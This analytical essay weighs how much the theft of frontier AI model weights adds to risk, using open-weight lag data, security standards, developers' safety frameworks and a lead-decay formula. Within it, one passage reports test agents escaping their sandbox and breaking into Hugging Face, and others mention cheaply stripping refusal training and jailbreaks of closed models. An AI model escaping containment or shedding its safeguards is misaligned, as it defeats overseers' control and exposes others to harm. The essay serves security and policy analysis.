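Anthropic tried to use the time by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April could have searched for the same flaws before they were fixed.

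The best reply is that defenders repair software much more slowly than the model finds flaws in it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 202 fixes among 26,153 findings after nearly five months, although Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. On either count, defenders had fixed less than 2% of the findings, so a lead of about five months doesn't help them much.

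But about nine in ten of those findings had not yet reached the people who maintain the software, because humans have to check each one first. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code are faster. Anthropic says its business customers used an ordinary public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So a few months seem to be worth a lot to an organisation like Mozilla and, so far, much less to volunteers. Slow repairs also leave more unpatched flaws for a thief to exploit.

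The security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that there was a jump at all. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He gives no test results, and Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos is better, though two versions of one browser make a rough comparison.

### Abilities that an average hides

Someone who wants to break into a network cares little about a model's average score over dozens of tests, but a small difference in that score can mean a large difference in how often the model completes a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attacks (0.95 to the power of 32), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 52%. This exaggerates the effect, because real attackers can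 often retry a failed step, though retrying sometimes sets off an alarm.

AISI's tests fit this pattern. Open-weight models trailed by about four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence. The pattern may not hold for every kind of long task, since Axios reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Because an average can hide small gaps as well as large ones, this argument supports measuring each dangerous ability separately but doesn't show how large each gap will be.

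### Models that the public can't use

Public comparisons usually count from the date a developer puts a model on sale. The developer has the model for some time before then, and a thief inside its systems could steal it during that period. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that the real risk to the United States is the theft of these internal models. It adds that Chinese developers could transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper ones, and so get around American limits on chip exports.

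Mythos Preview shows how much time a public comparison can leave out. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but held it back from the public because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of that class for general use. A comparison that started with Fable 5 would miss at least 63 days, about as long as the whole lag Raschka measured for the leading open-weight model in November 2026.

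A sceptic can fairly answer that nine weeks is not long, and that competition pushes developers to release what they have. But Fable 5 came with safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in a second version, Mythos 5, which it gave only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations. The public release therefore did little to reduce the value of theft to someone who wanted the blocked abilities, because that would take a free model that had them.

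The other reason to steal an internal model is that it might speed up AI research, which Banerjee, otherwise fairly sceptical, also accepts. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for SL5 mainly with this in mind. They expect that once a company comes close to automating its research, more of its best model's value will come from internal use than from customers. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, adds that this kind of lead can compound, because a model that speeds up research helps its owner build the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again.

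This is probably the only way stealing a model a few months ahead of the free ones could give the thief a lead of years. The thief would also need enough chips both to run the stolen model and to carry out the experiments it proposed, so a country short of chips would benefit less.

### Use without safeguards

RAND says that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model. Removing the refusal training costs very little. A research group run by Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves don't face the legal and commercial pressures that make a developer careful.

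Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also worries about who would end up in charge of a very capable system. He points out that most plans for keeping such a system under control depend on a cautious developer, and he suspects that anyone under enough pressure to steal a model will skip the precautions and race ahead.

The sceptics' answer about downloaded models applies here too. Missing safeguards add to the harm from theft only where the stolen model can do something dangerous that free ones can't. This limits the argument a good deal for older models, but hardly at all for a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026.

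Thieves also need hardware to run the weights they steal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses open-weight models as a fallback for countries that might lose access to closed ones, calls possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient" because the largest models need so many chips. The need for chips would mainly hold back thieves with little money, such as small criminal groups.

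### An intruder who stays

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once better models come out. Nevo agreed that this matters when countries compete economically. He was more concerned about someone using a model "to do something terrible", which they could still do after the developer had released a better one. That is true, but once someone can do the same thing with a free model, stolen weights no longer add anything for that purpose.

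A better answer to the objection that stolen models age is that the thief may be able to steal the next one too. Nevo described how a Russian espionage group got into SolarWinds, a company whose software manages other organisations' networks. The group tampered with the system that assembled the software, so that customers received a version with a backdoor while SolarWinds' programmers still saw clean code. It tested its malware on SolarWinds' servers for months before infecting any customers. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the group picked more than 200 of them to spy on, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. It had access for about 14 months before anyone noticed.

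RAND says that most intrusions by the most capable attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. AI companies release new models much faster than that. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic produced Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, among others. An intruder with access to the weights throughout those seven months could have copied each model, perhaps before it was announced. RAND also notes that a state can reuse its tools across many operations, so a later theft costs it much less than the first.

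The intruder may also be an employee, who keeps access for as long as the job lasts. Nevo imagines a company in which 50 people can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not stealing them. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody steals them is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

At least one group of hackers has shown both patience and an interest in proprietary AI. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes UNC6508, whose attacks on North American research organisations Google traced back to 2023. Google suspects attackers of running an open-weight model on their victims' computers, and says that UNC6508 has also targeted proprietary AI research. If the same people did both, they still wanted proprietary research despite having a free model. But research is not the same as weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* reported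 no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

Repeated theft is harder than these cases suggest, because weights are much bigger than emails or research notes, and defenders get another chance to notice each time someone copies them. Banerjee thought that a thief might get only one chance. Even Dean, who forecasts that China will steal a leading American model in early 2027, expects the US government to find out within a month and help the company tighten its security. The thief keeps an advantage only if they can steal new models about as fast as open-weight models catch up with the ones already stolen.

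### A lag that may grow

AISI doesn't claim to know whether the gap will widen or narrow, and says its results can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Cipher Brief's piece predicted that heavy American investment and limits on chip exports would maintain or even extend the American lead. If the gap did widen, stolen weights would keep their value for longer, and a company that had waited to find out might not be able to protect its weights in time.

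Thiergart and colleagues say that companies can't add the slowest parts of SL5 at short notice. These include specially shielded buildings and chips with security features that take manufacturers years to develop. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Dean thinks that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year even if the government made it a top priority. Ladish mentions five years of research and guesses that SL5 would cost a third of an AI company's budget, though he says that neither figure is well calibrated.

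Developers have promised much less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard that covers criminals, company insiders and broad, untargeted hacking by states. It doesn't cover a state that develops a new attack specifically against Anthropic. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

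So far the lag has shrunk. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for hacking ability through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. Dean also said in 2025 that strong free models would make security less of a priority for American companies. This makes it hard to justify running a whole company at SL5 today. The case for starting on the buildings and chips now is stronger, because a company can delay the measures that slow its researchers down until it has a model that needs them. A third of the budget would be a great deal to spend on this precaution, but that was Ladish's guess for all of SL5, and the early steps alone should cost less.

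## The view that one developer's security is worth little unless others hold back too

Even a developer that spent a third of its budget on security would protect only its own models. Anyone could download an equally capable model if another company published one, and a thief could steal one from a company with weaker security. On this view, guarding weights protects the public only if the other developers with comparable models guard theirs too and don't publish them.

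Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models, a thief tries to steal from all of them, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping the thief out. The chance that the thief gets none of the models is then 0.8^4, or about 41%. Perfect security at one developer would raise this only to 51%, while improving all four to 95% would raise it to 81%. If one developer publishes its weights, the chance is zero, whatever the other three do.

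This argument holds only if the models are equally capable. When one developer is well ahead, a thief can't get the same abilities anywhere else, so keeping them out of the thief's hands depends entirely on that developer's security. The argument is therefore much stronger for abilities that several companies' models share than for those of a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also concerns only public safety. A company may have good commercial reasons to guard a model even if a rival has published something just as dangerous.

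### What the developers have written

The leading closed developers accept much of this argument in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's protections lose much of their social value unless others adopt them too. In its framework that month, it added that its own adoption of the measures "may depend" on whether other organisations did the same, but it had dropped those words by September.

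The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous ability. It recommends SL2, plus extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, for models that could greatly help with major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. Google says that the whole field must adopt SL4, and that all its recommended levels will be of "limited social utility" if only some developers apply them.

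Google may lower a model's recommended security level if the model's abilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It may also accept security below the recommended level if it matches what other developers give similar models. This goes further than the argument supports, because a rival's model may be available to the public only through a guarded service, and a thief would still have to break in to get its weights. Weak security elsewhere makes Google's security less valuable, but it doesn't make it worthless the way publishing a similar model's weights does.

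Google doesn't appear to have announced lowering a level on these grounds. But the passage doesn't require an announcement, so outsiders might not find out if it did. A review of the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets stricter conditions. It allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with comparably dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

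The last condition would do little to constrain OpenAI if the rival's model were open-weight. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so almost any protection would exceed the rival's. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, and it does not commit to acknowledging that judgement publicly.

So far OpenAI seems not to have used the clause, and in 2026 it moved toward stronger safeguards instead. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability under the existing framework. Astra was the first model to reach that level,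 which calls for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic changed its commitments the most. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, some of the industry recommendations had previously been unconditional commitments by Anthropic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that such commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

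The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, recommends much stronger weight security for the industry than it commits Anthropic to providing on its own. For models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security of roughly SL4, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as they are now. For models that automate AI research, it again recommends about SL4 for the industry, while promising to complete ambitious research projects on security itself.

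Anthropic may also go ahead with a risky model partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. It must then explain how its rivals compare and what it did to warn the public. If this argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members, must approve the decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it feared a situation in which a cautious developer pauses while careless ones press on, though it said this had not yet happened.

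The link to competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. If it clearly leads in building a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it promises to match them. Anthropic also thinks that developers who joined a credible safety regime would no longer need to treat one another as threats to their weights, and would need to keep out only the strongest attackers outside the regime.

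### Marginal risk

These clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Its best-known statement is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They compared open-weight models with closed models and older tools such as web search. To judge a threat, they would first ask how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. Then they would look for evidence of what open models add and ask how easily society could defend against that added risk.

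To measure how much a model adds to the risk of email fraud, for example, a researcher would need to find out whether it lets criminals defraud more people than before. Showing that the model can write a convincing fraudulent email isn't enough, because criminals could already write such emails and spam filters already stop many of them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research of the time was mostly too incomplete to tell how much risk open models added.

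The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, used the same test in a July 2024 report on open weights. It advised the government not to restrict them at that point, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The test is sensible for a single decision. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a developer that withholds its own or spends heavily to guard it denies useful work to its customers and researchers without stopping any attacker. Applying the test also helps avoid blaming AI for harm that people would have done with a search engine.

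The test applies to theft as well as to publication. But a company can't base its security only on how its current model compares with open-weight models, because its next model may be much further ahead of them.

### How small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that each new model changes what the next one is compared with. OpenAI assessed marginal risk in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. It trained a copy of the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, call this comparison "a moving target" and point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without any comparable tests.

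Suppose that criminals can do 100 units of harm a year with the tools they have now, and that every developer will publish a model if it adds no more than 10% to the harm already possible. If a model that adds exactly 10% comes out every three months, the total reaches 146 after one year, 214 after two and 314 after three. The harm criminals can do has more than tripled, although every release stayed within the 10% limit.

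A fixed starting point would prevent this. If developers had agreed never to go more than 50% above the original 100, they could release the first four models but would have to hold back the fifth, which would take the total to 161.

Google and Anthropic already measure risk partly against fixed baselines. Google defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Both companies can therefore recognize that a model is dangerous even when rivals' models are just as dangerous, but they still let rivals' actions affect how they respond.

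Once one developer has published the fifth model in the example, another developer prevents nothing by withholding an equal one. A fixed limit works only if it binds everyone who can build such a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore calls for common standards, noting that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. It proposes tiers in which a developer must give stronger evidence of safety before publishing a more capable model.

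The example also leaves out defenders, who can use the new models too. If each release adds 10% to the harm and better defences then remove 10% of the result, the total stays almost level. After two years it is about 92 instead of 214. Much of the argument over open weights in 2026 was about whether defenders could keep up like this.

### The dispute of 2026

That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company through which most developers distribute open-weight models. On August 17 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew a wider lesson in a blog post, *The Defender's Window*. Earlier in the year OpenAI had begun giving its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, so that they would have a head start. Brockman wrote that other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind.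 He expected the next of these to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without naming it, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

Brockman wanted organisations to use AI to find and repair their weak points before attackers did, and he didn't ask for a ban. He had an OpenAI model examine his personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, though a simple personal website is much easier to repair than a hospital network. Brockman, whose company sells these tools, thinks AI could favour defenders in the longer run because it can write more secure code and prove mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws.

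In a cybersecurity plan from April, OpenAI had already predicted that AI with advanced hacking abilities would almost certainly become available worldwide, and said that democratic countries should turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. If that prediction is right, guarding the weights of such a model can only delay the spread of those abilities.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, answered Brockman three days later. Delangue (2026) agreed that defenders needed much more help, but wanted it to come from open models as well as paid services. He thought the real danger was the imbalance of power and resources between attackers and defenders.

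His company had a recent example. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first sent its logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then worked out what had happened using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers. Willison quotes its complaint that the guardrails of hosted models had hindered the defenders, while no usage policy bound the attacker.

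This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse, but weaker evidence that they need open weights, because a closed developer can lift its safeguards for people it trusts. Brockman recommended that security teams apply for such access to an OpenAI model before they need it. A team that hasn't applied in time or was turned down would still be better off with a model it can run itself.

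Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, thinks that companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts his view with that of Delangue, who says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast.

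SaferAI had also tested how readily models help with dangerous work. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can fix such flaws once it learns of them, whereas nobody can fix every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

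Papadatos seems right about speed, at least for now, because most defenders have been slow to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Delangue's argument would become stronger if repairs sped up as much as the search for flaws has. People may also have been alarmed too early. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites American and British government tests in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit.

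Supporters of open weights have reasons unrelated to hacking. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs offline on a phone. Neither group could have rented what it needed. These are strong arguments against banning all open models, but a rule limited to the most dangerous ones would presumably not affect either project.

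Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's September report. The White House instead has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risk of certain closed models, and The Next Web says it reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far. If the collective-action argument is right, this gap matters because open models could make it pointless for closed developers to control access to theirs.

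An American ban would have faced a similar problem. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of them. American law could stop American companies from publishing weights, and perhaps stop American businesses from using Chinese ones, but it couldn't keep a criminal in another country from downloading them.

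An effective limit would therefore need China's agreement, or at least the cooperation of its leading developers. The Next Web reports that Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI, and that China's rules target political content more than catastrophic misuse. Chinese companies sometimes hold back on their own. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for safety tests, and Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but neither step kept a capable model off the internet for long.

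If governments persuaded every developer to stop publishing dangerous models, closed developers would need more security than they have now. Attackers who can currently download a model a few months behind the best would have to steal one instead, and each theft would gain them much more.

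## How to count what theft adds

What an attacker gains from a theft depends on what they could have had without it. For many people that means an open-weight model or a paid account, but a company with good engineers may have a better option, either a model of its own or one it has trained on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The same stolen model can therefore be worth a lot to a criminal group and very little to a rival developer.

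American trade secret law relies on much the same comparison. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the states, lets courts ban a thief from using a stolen secret. The official comment on the act explains that the ban should last only long enough to remove the thief's "lead time" over honest competitors. It cites a case between the ski makers K-2 and Head, in which the court limited the ban to at most the time the defendant would have needed to discover the secrets lawfully. Information that competitors can readily find by proper means doesn't count as a trade secret under the act.

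### A lead that shrinks every month

The courts count only time, but for a stolen model it also matters how far ahead the thief is. This reference's own illustrative calculation includes both. Suppose the stolen model scores g points higher than the thief's best alternative on some scale of ability, and the alternative improves by r points a month. The stolen copy doesn't improve, so the lead shrinks by r points each month and disappears after L = g/r months. Plotted against time, the lead forms a triangle of height g and length L. The total gain is the triangle's area, gL/2, which equals rL²/2 because g = rL. It is measured in point-months, where one point-month is one point of extra ability for one month.

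In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. With g = 8 and L = 4, the alternative improves by 2 points a month and the theft is worth 16 point-months. If the lag is instead seven months, about what some tests of hacking ability have found, and the pace is the same, the lead starts at 14 points and the total is 49 point-months. The lag is 75% longer, but the total is about three times as large because the thief starts further ahead and stays ahead for longer.

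This result depends on the pace staying the same. If the lag grew to seven months only because the alternatives were improving more slowly, the lead would still start at 8 points, and the total would rise by 75% to 28, in proportion to the lag.

The pace of 2 points a month may be too fast. Epoch AI finds that the best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 a month. The best open-weight score rose from 148.2 with Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026 to 157.3 with Kimi K3 in mid-July, or about 1.6 a month. At 1.6 points a month, an 8-point lead lasts five months and adds up to 20 point-months. At 1.2, it lasts nearly seven months and adds up to about 27. The lead, the lag and these rates are not fully consistent, partly because the four-month lag is measured by counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one that scores slightly higher. So 16 point-months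 is probably a low estimate for a thief whose best alternative is an open-weight model.

Even the higher estimates are far less than the years of advantage that *AI Security Priorities* suggests a theft could erase. At 14 points a year, a two-year lead would be 28 points, three and a half times the gap Epoch AI measured.

Small changes in timing matter a great deal when the lag is short. If the thief needs a month to get the model running, three months of the lead remain. At 2 points a month, the total falls from 16 point-months to 9, so losing a quarter of the time removes nearly half the value. With a seven-month lag, the same delay reduces the total from 49 to 36, a loss of about a quarter. A thief who takes a model two months before its release starts with a 12-point lead that lasts six months, for a total of 36 point-months. Two months is about how long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before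 it released a model of that class to the public.

### Chips and costs

A thief with few chips can't use all of this lead. If they can run only a quarter of the work they want the model to do, the 16 point-months become 4. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a future in which companies stop training larger models and instead use much more computing power per answer. Stealing weights would then save only the cost of training, which would keep falling. A thief who used the model as widely as its owner would spend far more than that on running it.

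Training has kept growing at some developers. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative for Grok 4, imply that xAI used about 24 times as much computing power to train that model as OpenAI used for GPT-4. But running a model takes computing power whether or not training grows. Ord gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much computing power per answer improves a model about as much as five times as much training. A thief who saves chips by giving the model less time to think therefore gets a weaker model. In the formula, the shortage of chips then reduces g as well as the amount of work the thief can do.

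The costs of theft are in dollars, so subtracting them requires a dollar price for a point-month. If a theft costs $10 million, RAND's upper figure for a standard state operation, 16 point-months are worth stealing only if each is worth more than $625,000 to a thief who can run everything they want. For a thief with a quarter of the chips they need, each would have to be worth more than $2.5 million, or about $816,000 if the lag is seven months. A point-month has no established price, and its value surely differs between a spy agency and a ransomware gang.

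The risks of exposure and retaliation also reduce the value of theft, though they're harder to quantify. If a thief may get only one chance, as Banerjee suggests, stealing today's model could mean giving up a better one next year. The thief would do well to wait for a model further ahead of the free ones, perhaps one its developer hasn't released.

### When the lead doesn't shrink steadily

Open-weight models improve in jumps, when someone releases a new one, so the thief keeps the whole lead between releases. If a single release closed an 8-point gap at the end of four months, the theft would be worth 32 point-months, instead of the 16 from a gap that closed steadily.

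Epoch AI's 2026 scores allow a more realistic example. Suppose someone had stolen GPT-5.5 Pro on its release date, April 23, when its score of 161.7 was 10.7 points above that of the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. The lead would have held until June 16, when GLM-5.2 cut it to 9.7 points, and Kimi K3 would have cut it to 4.4 on July 16. Over those twelve weeks the thief would have collected about 29 point-months, compared with about 22 if the lead had shrunk by 2 points a month. The 9.7-point lead would have lasted somewhat longer, because Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only at the end of July, according to AISI. Until then, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model that people could run themselves.

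Because open-weight models improve in jumps, the value of a theft depends partly on lucky timing. Someone who stole GPT-5.5 Pro in early July would have lost more than half the lead within weeks. A thief who can choose the timing would gain the most soon after a developer finishes a strong model and well before the next big open-weight release, if they can predict it.

Some jobs only require a model to pass a threshold of ability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that predicts a model's result from its index score. Where the curve is steep, a few extra index points can take a model from failing most of the test to passing most of it. Further points add very little value for that job. If the stolen model only just passes the threshold, the theft is worth a fixed amount for each month of the lag, so a seven-month lag makes it worth 1.75 times as much as a four-month lag, instead of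 three times.

The threshold may also be lower than the stolen model's score. If it is 4 points lower and free models improve by 2 points a month, they'll reach it two months before they match the stolen model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Someone who wants to do this doesn't need to steal a closed model, even a much better one.

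Repeated theft raises the total most. An intruder who can copy every new closed model as soon as it is ready stays 8 points ahead, or 96 point-months a year. One theft every four months would give 48, three times the value of a single theft. Even if open-weight models lag by only a few months, an intruder who keeps access could therefore keep an advantage for years.

### Points, usefulness and harm

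Epoch AI chose the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. A point therefore isn't a unit of usefulness, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that still held, a model 8 points ahead could complete tasks about three times as long, and one 14 points ahead could complete tasks about seven times as long.

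The answer depends somewhat on the unit. Adding up the difference in task length instead of the difference in points makes a seven-month lag worth about 2.5 times as much as a four-month one, rather than three times. The longer lag is still worth disproportionately more, but the exact multiple is unreliable. The formula is more useful for comparing two thefts than for estimating the value of either.

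A bigger problem is that the thief's gain can be a very poor guide to the harm others suffer. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put hacking tools up for auction that it said came from the US National Security Agency. It wanted half a billion dollars to release the rest of its collection, and had received about $24 when Fortune (2016) reported on the auction. Fortune (2017) described the auction as unsuccessful, but the group published some of the tools anyway in April 2017. One of them, EternalBlue, led to the infection of more than 200,000 machines within two weeks, according to Packt's *Pandora's box busts open*. It was also used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which cost organisations billions of dollars.

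Many observers thought the auction was a publicity stunt, so the group may never have wanted money. Even so, a security team that judged the tools by their resale price would have guarded them far too lightly. Stolen weights would be harder to misuse on this scale, because the largest models need expensive hardware and EternalBlue didn't. But someone who published them would also give up any advantage over other attackers while creating the greatest risk to the public.

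The gain can also exceed the harm. A company that used a stolen model to write ordinary software might save a lot of money without endangering anyone outside the industry.

Harm to the public also depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw that open-weight models will find four months later. If defenders repair it in one month, theft exposes them to extra danger for at most one month. If the repair takes six months, the extra danger lasts at most four, because attackers could then find the flaw with an open-weight model anyway. The limit is the repair time or the lag between the models, whichever is shorter. Faster repairs can therefore reduce the harm from theft even when they don't reduce the thief's other gains.

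### Where the three views differ

The formula measures what a theft adds, which may be more than one developer's security can prevent. Suppose the best closed model is 8 points ahead of open-weight models and a rival's model, which is easier to steal, is 5 points ahead. If those leads shrink by 2 points a month, stealing the best model is worth 16 point-months and stealing the rival's is worth 6.25. Perfect security for the best model would deny the thief only 9.75 point-months, because they could still steal the rival's. If the two models were equally good, that security would deny the thief nothing.

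People who think security must be shared mainly argue about this difference. The other two camps disagree more about how long the lead lasts and how often a thief can renew it.

| Quantity | Theft now adds little | Theft still adds a great deal | Security must be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lead (g) | Small, because free models are nearly as good | Larger for some dangerous abilities and for unreleased models | Small over any similar model that is easier to get |
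| Length of the lead (L) | A few months, and getting shorter | Longer if the thief takes a model before release, and it may grow | Ends when any developer publishes an equal model |
| How the lead shrinks | Free models soon make up most of it | It can stay whole until a free model passes a threshold | Not the main dispute |
| Number of thefts | Perhaps only one | Many, if an intruder keeps access | The thief can try several developers |
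| Share the thief can run | Limited by expensive chips | Large enough for a state or a rich company | Not the main dispute |
| Cost of theft | High once exposure and retaliation count | Affordable for a state, and lower for later thefts | Set by the least protected developer with a similar model |
| Harm to the public | Mostly possible with free models already | Possibly severe within a few months | Hard for one developer to prevent alone |

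## How far open-weight models trail in general ability

Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models when Meta released it in July 2024 range from 16 months to no gap, depending on the method. A 2024 Epoch AI report counted 16 months from GPT-4's release until Llama matched it, and estimated that open-weight models in general were about a year behind. Raschka counted 71 days from May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first closed model to reach Llama's score. In October 2025, Epoch AI rated Llama level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Llama was released, because Llama scored only two points lower, a difference too small to be sure of.

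All three figures can be right. Llama took 16 months to catch up with GPT-4, but by then it was clearly the better model. Closed models had not improved much in that time because, according to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had been making GPT-4 cheaper and faster.

For a thief, the most important measure is how long open-weight models take to catch up with the stolen one. Someone who stole GPT-4 on its release day would have stayed ahead of them for 16 months. But nobody can measure this for a new closed model until an open-weight model has caught up, so most current estimates are made by counting back from the best open-weight model to the first closed model that scored at least as high. That can give a much shorter lag. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and it took more than eight months for an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, to beat it. Counting back from Kimi K2.6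 gives a lag of only about five months, because it scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 in November 2025.

### Why the lag grows between releases

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on December 1, and 177 days behind by December 3.

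The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Lags measured on release days are therefore the low points. If a new open-weight leader comes out every three months and is two months behind at release, the lag ranges from two to five months and averages three and a half.

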